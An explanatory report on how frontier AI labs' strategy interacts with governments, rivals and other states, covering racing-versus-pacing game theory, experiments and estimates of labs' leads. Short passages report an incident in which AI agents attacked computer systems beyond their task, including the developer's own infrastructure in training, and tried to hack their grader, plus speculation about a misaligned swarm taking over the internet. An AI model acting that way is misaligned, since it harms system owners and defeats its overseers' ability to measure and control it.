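# How a frontier AI lab's strategy should account for the US government, other labs and other states

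## Why can a lab not decide alone what is safe to do?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. People use the term loosely, but California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives it a legal definition. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a large general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year.

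In early December 2026, three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train very large models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI are further behind. On the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 had 65 points in late November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

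A lab decides what to train, which models its own staff may use and for what, what to release, to whom and at what price, which research to publish, and how closely to guard the rest. It can release a model with different safeguards for different customers, or only to some customers. In November 2026 Anthropic sold one underlying model in two forms, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Fable 5.2 for general customers, and Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers. The Chinese company Baidu instead published the weights of a new model, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Weights are the numbers that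 make up a trained model. Once they are published, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and its developer cannot take it back.

### Misalignment and the question of speed

A lab cannot decide alone what is safe to do because its mistakes may harm people outside the company. Criminals and hostile states can misuse a capable model. A model can also be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is equally misaligned could take over the internet.

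The time available for fixing such faults may be shrinking because of automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI, for example by designing and running the experiments behind its own successor. Better AI can then speed up the next round of research, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this loop had been driving drastically faster progress since roughly that summer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place at each level of capability, includes a threshold for automated AI research. The company will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is a plausible cause.

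Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, regardless of the state of safety work. For example, a lab is racing if it starts to train a successor before it knows why the current model attacked the wrong targets. Pacing means developing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up, without halting development. A lab that keeps training but holds each release until outside evaluators have checked the safeguards is pacing. Amodei carefully distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he called both infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

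How much a lab can slow down without losing its place depends on its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the lab's current capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026. That figure measures how long ago the leaders had the same score, and catching up to the December 3 frontier could take more or less time. The lead also depends on the skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

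### Who else has a say

The outside actors closest to a lab are its rivals, followed by the developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The US government is several actors. The White House sets policy, the Commerce Department runs export controls, the Defense Department buys AI and can drop a supplier, Congress and the individual states make law, and judges rule on what the others do. Even one of these actors can have competing aims. President Trump unveiled a voluntary safety accord with six companies on September 29, 2026 while continuing to back rapid AI development, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. China is a competitor, a possible thief and a possible party to an agreement. Other governments set the terms for US labs to sell in their markets.

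States and labs have unequal powers. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists the strategically important actions open to each. A state can regulate, nationalise or fund a company, or attack one abroad. A lab can build or hold back, publish, persuade, and make agreements with other labs.

Governments and other labs change a lab's options in four ways: they increase what it loses by delaying, they grant or withhold permission, they take or damage its work, and they make joint restraint possible or impossible.

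A lab that slows down may lose the money it would need to catch up. In theory the leading labs could slow down whenever they liked, as AP pointed out in *The problem with slowing down AI* in September 2026, but each new capability helps a lab justify its next funding round, data centre or share offering, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters. Open-weight developers add to the pressure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding tasks that had taken Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. If such models stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the price, a lab that stands still will find it hard to charge a premium.

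Governments mostly decide what a lab is permitted to do. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026) thought in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that this could amount to a slowdown in practice. The US government can also use export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, as it did with an order in June 2026. A government can also oppose a slowdown, and AP counted Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated one.

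A lab's safeguards protect only the copies of a model that the lab controls, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers of the most capable models make a strong case that not even top-tier states could cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. A lab may thus have to work out how well it can withstand foreign intelligence services before it can decide whether a model is safe to train. Others can also acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Tom's Hardware described distillation as the widely presumed source of much of the Chinese labs' progress, though several of those labs deny this.

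A lab needs the consent of others for joint restraint, and the steps in Amodei's September plan differ in how much they require. The first step is to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety reviewers with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. Anthropic committed to this on its own. The next step is for labs in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This requires rival labs to agree, and some forms also need government support because of legal obstacles. The last step is coordination with authoritarian states, which only governments can negotiate.

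By then, unwillingness to slow down had become less of an obstacle. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. On September 12, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace in the span of nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist yet.

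### A risk that the labs share

A lab that makes itself safe removes only its own part of the total risk. Suppose three labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 14%. If one lab makes itself perfectly safe, the chance falls to just under 10%, and that lab is as exposed to the remaining risk as everyone else. With ten such labs, making one perfectly safe lowers the total from 40% to 37%.

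A lab that speeds up gets the whole advantage of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger it adds, so it has less reason to be careful. The economist Li Gan calls this the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's illustrative model, three racing labs create a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common rule that slowed all three would cut it to 6%. If only one lab slowed by the same amount, its rivals would slow a little too, but the chance would still be 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and these numbers are not forecasts. But the share of the reduction that one lab can achieve alone hardly changes, at 28 to 30%, when the slowdown is less drastic in both cases.

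Labs may rush even though a catastrophe would destroy them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if every player suffers the same loss whoever causes it, the loss appears on both sides of each player's comparison between rushing and waiting and cancels out, so it does not deter them, however large it is. In Gan's model, labs do hold back somewhat, because each knows that its own speed adds to the total risk. A lab's restraint therefore depends largely on whether its leaders believe that their own haste changes the odds, or that someone else will bring the danger about regardless.

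Anthropic's policy includes a version of this reasoning. The company used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since early 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter alone. It argues that if one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument favors Anthropic's interest in continuing to build models, though that does not make it wrong.

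A lab's conduct also changes what its rivals do. Amodei thinks that good practice spreads, and he cites Anthropic's experience in recruiting. When candidates told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies became much more interested in adopting it. He concedes that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to that concession by arguing that a safety-minded lab that races gives others a reason to race, and that Anthropic's standards are too low to make the trade-off worthwhile. Neither man measures these effects. If either is large, a lab's contribution to the risk includes how much it hurries other labs or makes them more careful, as well as what its own models might do.

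### Allowed, affordable, safer

"Is it safe to do this?" can mean "Is the lab allowed to do it?", "Can the lab's business withstand it?" or "Would it make the world safer?" Governments and courts decide what a lab is allowed to do. Whether its business can withstand the choice depends on its rivals, customers and investors. Whether the world gets safer depends on what everyone does, and no single actor can settle that.

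The law, investors' interests, a lab's promises and shared safety can conflict. A lab can lawfully put all its spare computing power into automated AI research, and investors may reward it for doing so, even as the shared risk goes up. It would also break no promise, because the September accord sets no limit on speed, as Gan observes. An agreement between rivals to slow down might make everyone safer and still be illegal without government help.

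Whether a lab can wait is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because a lab can always say that it can't. Sometimes it plainly can. According to AP, OpenAI said in September that it was putting off its share offering for the year while its safety efforts continued. The limit is also vague for countries. Amodei holds that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But when Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, so the limit will be easy to invoke against any slowdown.

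Embedded evaluators are an easier case. Anthropic needed no permission to let them in and judged the burden acceptable, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But evaluators can check whether a lab keeps its word without slowing anyone down. A lab can also pause without permission, but whether it can do so without falling behind depends on its lead, and whether the pause makes anyone safer depends on what other labs do in the meantime. In Gan's model, the other labs slow down a little, whereas Anthropic says the least careful of them would take the lead.

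## When does competition push labs to move faster than is safe?

If one lab holds back, its rivals may hold back too, or they may try to get ahead. Economists study such choices as games, in which each player picks a strategy and everyone's payoff depends on what all the players pick. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own. A race that every lab regrets can still be an equilibrium, because a lab that slows down alone may end up even worse off.

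### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability depends on luck, but it chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning only by lowering s, which makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

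Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, so a larger µ means that cutting safety helps less. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, where s is the level of safety and e is the enmity between teams. The downside is a higher risk of disaster in the one case in n (the number of teams) in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the downside balance at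 s = µ/(e × n). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety; otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

Knowledge makes things worse. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to cut even more. The smaller its advantage, the more it has to cut. Here are the chances of disaster that follow from the formulas when µ = 2:

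| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own skill level and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, teams that know every team's skill level are safer than teams that know only their own.

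The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its safety level only once. A team that learns a rival is close can choose a lower safety level, but it can't offer to slow down if the rival does, or threaten to speed up if the rival doesn't.

### Racing and pacing against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, the players respond to each other. The paper is dated September 24, twelve days after the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace.

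In the model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is safe, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and society's general readiness advance. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it crosses, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because an AI model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

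Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, and a is larger than b. Firms discount future profits at rate r. For a worked example, take r = 0.3, a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and g = 0.5, measure time in years, and let the hazard above the line be a constant h. (The numbers are only for illustration, as nobody has measured the real ones.) If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a year. If both pace, moving along the safety line at half speed, profits grow at only 0.1 a year, but there is no risk. For two firms that start level with each other on the line, pacing forever is worth

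1 / (r − g(a − b)) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

times their current annual profit. Racing forever is worth

1 / (r − a + b + h) = 1 / (0.1 + h).

With no hazard, racing would be worth 10. The two values are equal at h = 0.10, or roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster each year, and above that both firms prefer pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh show that this preference doesn't settle what happens:

| Hazard h | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
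|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.20 | 18% | 3.3 | 5 | Either |
| 0.35 | 30% | 2.2 | 5 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the three regions are at h = 0.10 and h = 0.30.

At h = 0.20, both firms would be better off if they both paced. But if a firm's rival will race whatever it does, the firm's prospects are worth 3.3 if it races too and only 1.7 if it keeps to the safety line. Keeping to the line doesn't remove the danger, because the rival still crosses it, and the firm's own profits shrink by about 10% a year. Both firms face this choice, so both race. A smaller loss can also be enough to rule out slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows to the safe speed until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, loses only 1.5% of what it would have gained by racing throughout.

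The heads of two labs have described themselves as in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

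When both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up (1 − g)a of its own growth but avoids (1 − g)b of harm from its rival's progress. Each firm's net loss is (1 − g)(a − b) = 0.10 a year, so slowing together is worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.10. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)a = 0.30, because its rival's progress still harms it as much as before. It will accept this loss only if the hazard is above 0.30 and it is ahead, so that its own restraint keeps the frontier on the line. Firms can therefore get stuck in a race they both dislike when the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.30. The width of this range is (1 − g)b, so it grows with the harm from a rival's progress.

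Pacing can hold in the middle range because each firm can react to the other. If one firm breaks away, the other races to catch up and is soon right behind it, so the first firm gets the racing value of 3.3 instead of 5. A threat to race forever after any breach can also sustain pacing.

Below h = 0.10, the two firms would choose to race even if they could sign a binding contract to pace, so competition isn't the cause. At h = 0.09, the chance of disaster is still nearly 9% a year, but the firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of the wider harm into account.

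Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. In the worked example at h = 0.20, one of the paper's results implies that the firms could take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. So an agreement that suits the labs could leave some of the danger in place.

Pacing is also easiest to start early, before firms are far above the safety line. At h = 0.20, the paper's formulas imply that two level firms would rather race on than pause if they are already above the line by more than about 0.8 of a year's full-speed progress. This is because safety would need more than a year and a half to catch up, and the danger would continue all that time.

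Faster safety research makes models safer and also lets a lab keep to the safety line while giving up less growth. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, this smaller loss of growth would lower the two boundaries from 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.04 and 0.12. When a lab speeds up safety research that its rivals can use, they also give up less growth by keeping to the line.

### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's speed immediately. Real labs train and use AI models internally before releasing them, and rivals mostly see the releases. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build up a lead before its rival notices. With a lag of one year and g = 0.5, it gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress and keeps it after the rival starts racing too.

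Pacing survives longer lags when the hazard is higher. In the worked example, the longest lag it survives is about three months at h = 0.11, 1.3 years at h = 0.15 and 2.9 years at h = 0.20. Above h = 0.30, it survives any lag. Secrecy is therefore most damaging where firms only slightly prefer pacing. Anything that lets rivals see a lab's internal progress sooner, such as embedded evaluators, makes pacing easier to sustain.

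In this version of the model, an AI system poses no danger until its release, which is doubtful. Clark recounts in *Import AI 468* that, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure while still in training. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a secret race exposes everyone to the risk before the rival knows about it.

*Racing to Ruin* covers a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from developing the technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from going further. Competition for market share can push that point later. In one of the paper's examples, firms stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.3 if they split the market evenly whatever they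 do, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if market shares follow capability.

If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. If they would learn sooner, the race ends, but each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has.

In the last part of the paper, each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, and when it is weak, an endless race between two reasonable firms becomes unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" because faster detection rewards a firm for stopping first but also reduces what it loses by waiting to see what its rival does. When suspicion is moderate, a little more transparency can therefore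 eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only much faster detection restores it.

These results seem to contradict the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous because a team that finds a rival close behind can respond only by cutting safety. When firms can respond over time, a firm is less likely to break an agreement if it knows a rival will see the breach and respond. So a lab probably helps by showing rivals that it is keeping to an agreed pace. Without such an agreement, news that a rival is about to catch up may do harm.

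### How much of the race is about the prize?

A lab may race because others bear most of the danger it creates, or because it wants to win the market. Gan tries to separate these motives in the three-lab model that compared one lab's restraint with a common rule. The model's "takeoff period" starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and they finish the period in 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months.

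That rule is much closer to a pause than to pacing, because it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power while safety research continues. It would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A milder rule, which could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, would lower the risk only to 47%.

Gan then removes one motive at a time. If speed no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If instead each lab counts all the danger that its own research adds but still competes for the prize, the risk falls to 33%, and competition for the prize accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. These two estimates of competition's share differ because the motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight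 to every other reason to hurry. The estimates average 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, they are 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%.

These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan has no direct measure of how much a head start is worth, so the model uses the value at which labs would choose the 50% research share that Gan assumed. At that value, a one-year lead gives a lab 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. The model therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of the research share the other motives can't explain. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a race at full speed.

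More labs make the race worse in this model. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk. Three labs would put in 50% and face a 75% risk. Four or five labs would put in everything they don't spend on safety and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each extra lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. This is an argument for fewer frontier labs, a conclusion that serves the existing labs' interests. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits.

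Requiring more safety work would reduce risk substantially, but labs would offset part of the gain by going faster. In Gan's model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research instead makes firms more willing to pace themselves, because there is a threshold below which there is no risk. Gan's model has no such threshold, so labs always gain by trading some of the added safety for speed. Which model is more realistic depends on whether anyone can identify a level of capability that is safe enough.

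Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's capabilities, so each would bear the full danger of what it added. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls well short of this. Labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. If one lab releases a model's weights months after training it, the release may simply help the others catch up.

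### People and language models in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like the players in these models. Of 471 volunteers recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

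The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or half of that if the two were tied. But a winner, unlike a loser, could then lose everything it had earned. This risk grew with the share of its choices that were Unsafe. A winner that always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses held up. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference to how often people chose Unsafe, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often, so the danger had some influence.

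The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe as after the opponent had chosen Safe. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers warn against reading it as causal. But it fits the idea that restraint and haste both spread by imitation, which the "either" region of Fudenberg and Koh's model requires.

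The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind is linked to choosing Unsafe only when the analysis lets the effect of position vary with the players' last moves. The link then holds for pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant in one version of this analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.11). Labs that fall behind may well take more risks, but this experiment is not strong evidence that they do.

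*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 420 sequences of play by language models, 60 from each of seven models, with 340 by humans in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Each model also played much more uniformly than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People were far less sensitive to the stated risk.

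These models are poor stand-ins for lab executives. When the researchers changed what they told a model about its company executive's attitude to risk, from the most cautious description to the boldest, its share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model may also fail to follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model tested separately, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race. The researchers didn't report the same check for the seven models in the main comparison. In races with three to five players, the share of Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs also changed with that number, so this result is weak evidence about whether more labs make a race worse.

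### What the games leave out

In both experiments, only a winner can suffer the setback, and its opponent loses nothing. The experiments can therefore show how people react to a rival's haste, but not how they behave when that haste might ruin them too.

The theoretical models include the risk of a catastrophe that ruins every player, but they simplify the players. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that differ only in how far each has progressed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lists similar limits in its own model, which has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, however much they invest in it. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period and earns nothing from customers during it. A real lab can change course every month and may need current revenue to pay for future computing power.

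None of these games includes a government, so no one can block a release, fine a lab that breaks away or buy from the more careful one. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although states can make threats that firms cannot.

Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out disagreement about the danger, which is perhaps its most important omission. Both firms in the model know the hazard, but real labs don't. In the worked example, a lab that puts h at 0.20 values pacing at 5 and racing at 3.3, so it would pace if its rival did. A rival that puts h at 0.05 values racing at 6.7 and will break away from any joint slowdown, even if it trusts the other lab completely and can see everything that lab does. More openness about progress wouldn't change the rival's mind, because it would need evidence about the hazard itself, for instance from tests of how often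 the models pursue aims that nobody gave them.

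## How large is a lab's lead, and what can it be used for?

Analysts estimate a lab's lead by comparing existing models and guessing how fast a rival will close the gap, because nobody can observe in advance how long the rival will take to catch up. Their estimates can range from days to many months, depending on which models they compare and how.

### Turning points into months

Most comparisons start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, so Epoch AI merges many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave a score of 174 to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points were worth

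5 / 14 = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months.

On November 17, eight days after the release of Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The 4.3-month figure was a reasonable measure of how much better Fable 5.2 was than GPT-6 Astra, but a poor forecast of when OpenAI would catch up, because OpenAI was already close to finishing its next model. A lab's scores jump when it releases a model, so the lab with the newest model tends to look further ahead than it is.

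The scores are also imprecise. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range covers nearly six months of progress, which is more than the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Errors that affect both models alike cancel out, but the gap is still weak evidence of a four-month lead.

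A lead's length in months also depends on how many points models gain each year. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, five points equal 3.7 months of progress. Which model is the runner-up also depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, PYMNTS reported.

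### How much more can the leader do?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains a scale that is easier to interpret. METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to do the work.

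Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months. A lead of 4.3 months is then worth a factor of

2^(4.3 / 3.6) ≈ 2.3

in task length. The longest horizon they found for a public model was 27 hours. If the leader is at 27 hours, a rival 4.3 months behind would be at about 12.

The 2.3-fold lead on METR's tasks does not show that the leader's models do 2.3 times as much useful research. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who attempt them have no more context than a new hire, whereas work inside a lab is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam uses such company data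 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam is right that a lead on tidy tasks needn't carry over to messy ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify as it has in programming and mathematics. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

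### What outsiders can't see

Public scores leave out the models that labs keep to themselves. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. At that time, Anthropic had three models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR's report, so the gap may have narrowed since.

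A lab's real lead over a rival depends on the unreleased models of both. Suppose one lab's best public model is 4.3 months ahead of its rival's, and its best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one. If the rival's best internal model is only one month ahead of its best public one, the real lead is 7.3 months. If instead the rival is holding back four months of progress and the leader one, the real lead is 1.3 months.

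Safeguards can also distort the scores. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, the safeguards sent roughly 8% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Other evaluators got refusals, which they could count as failures. Nobody could independently test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released publicly. A careful lab may therefore look weaker in public tests than a careless one with an equally capable model.

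Computing power can reveal a lead earlier, because a lab needs the chips before it can train the model. But it is a poor guide to how well the lab uses those chips. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so anyone tracking only Anthropic's training chips would have missed the change.

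Chips also determine how much work a lab can get from a finished model. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Two labs with equally good models can therefore build their next ones at different speeds if one has more chips.

A lab has reasons to keep all this secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. That may well protect the lead, but outsiders then have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

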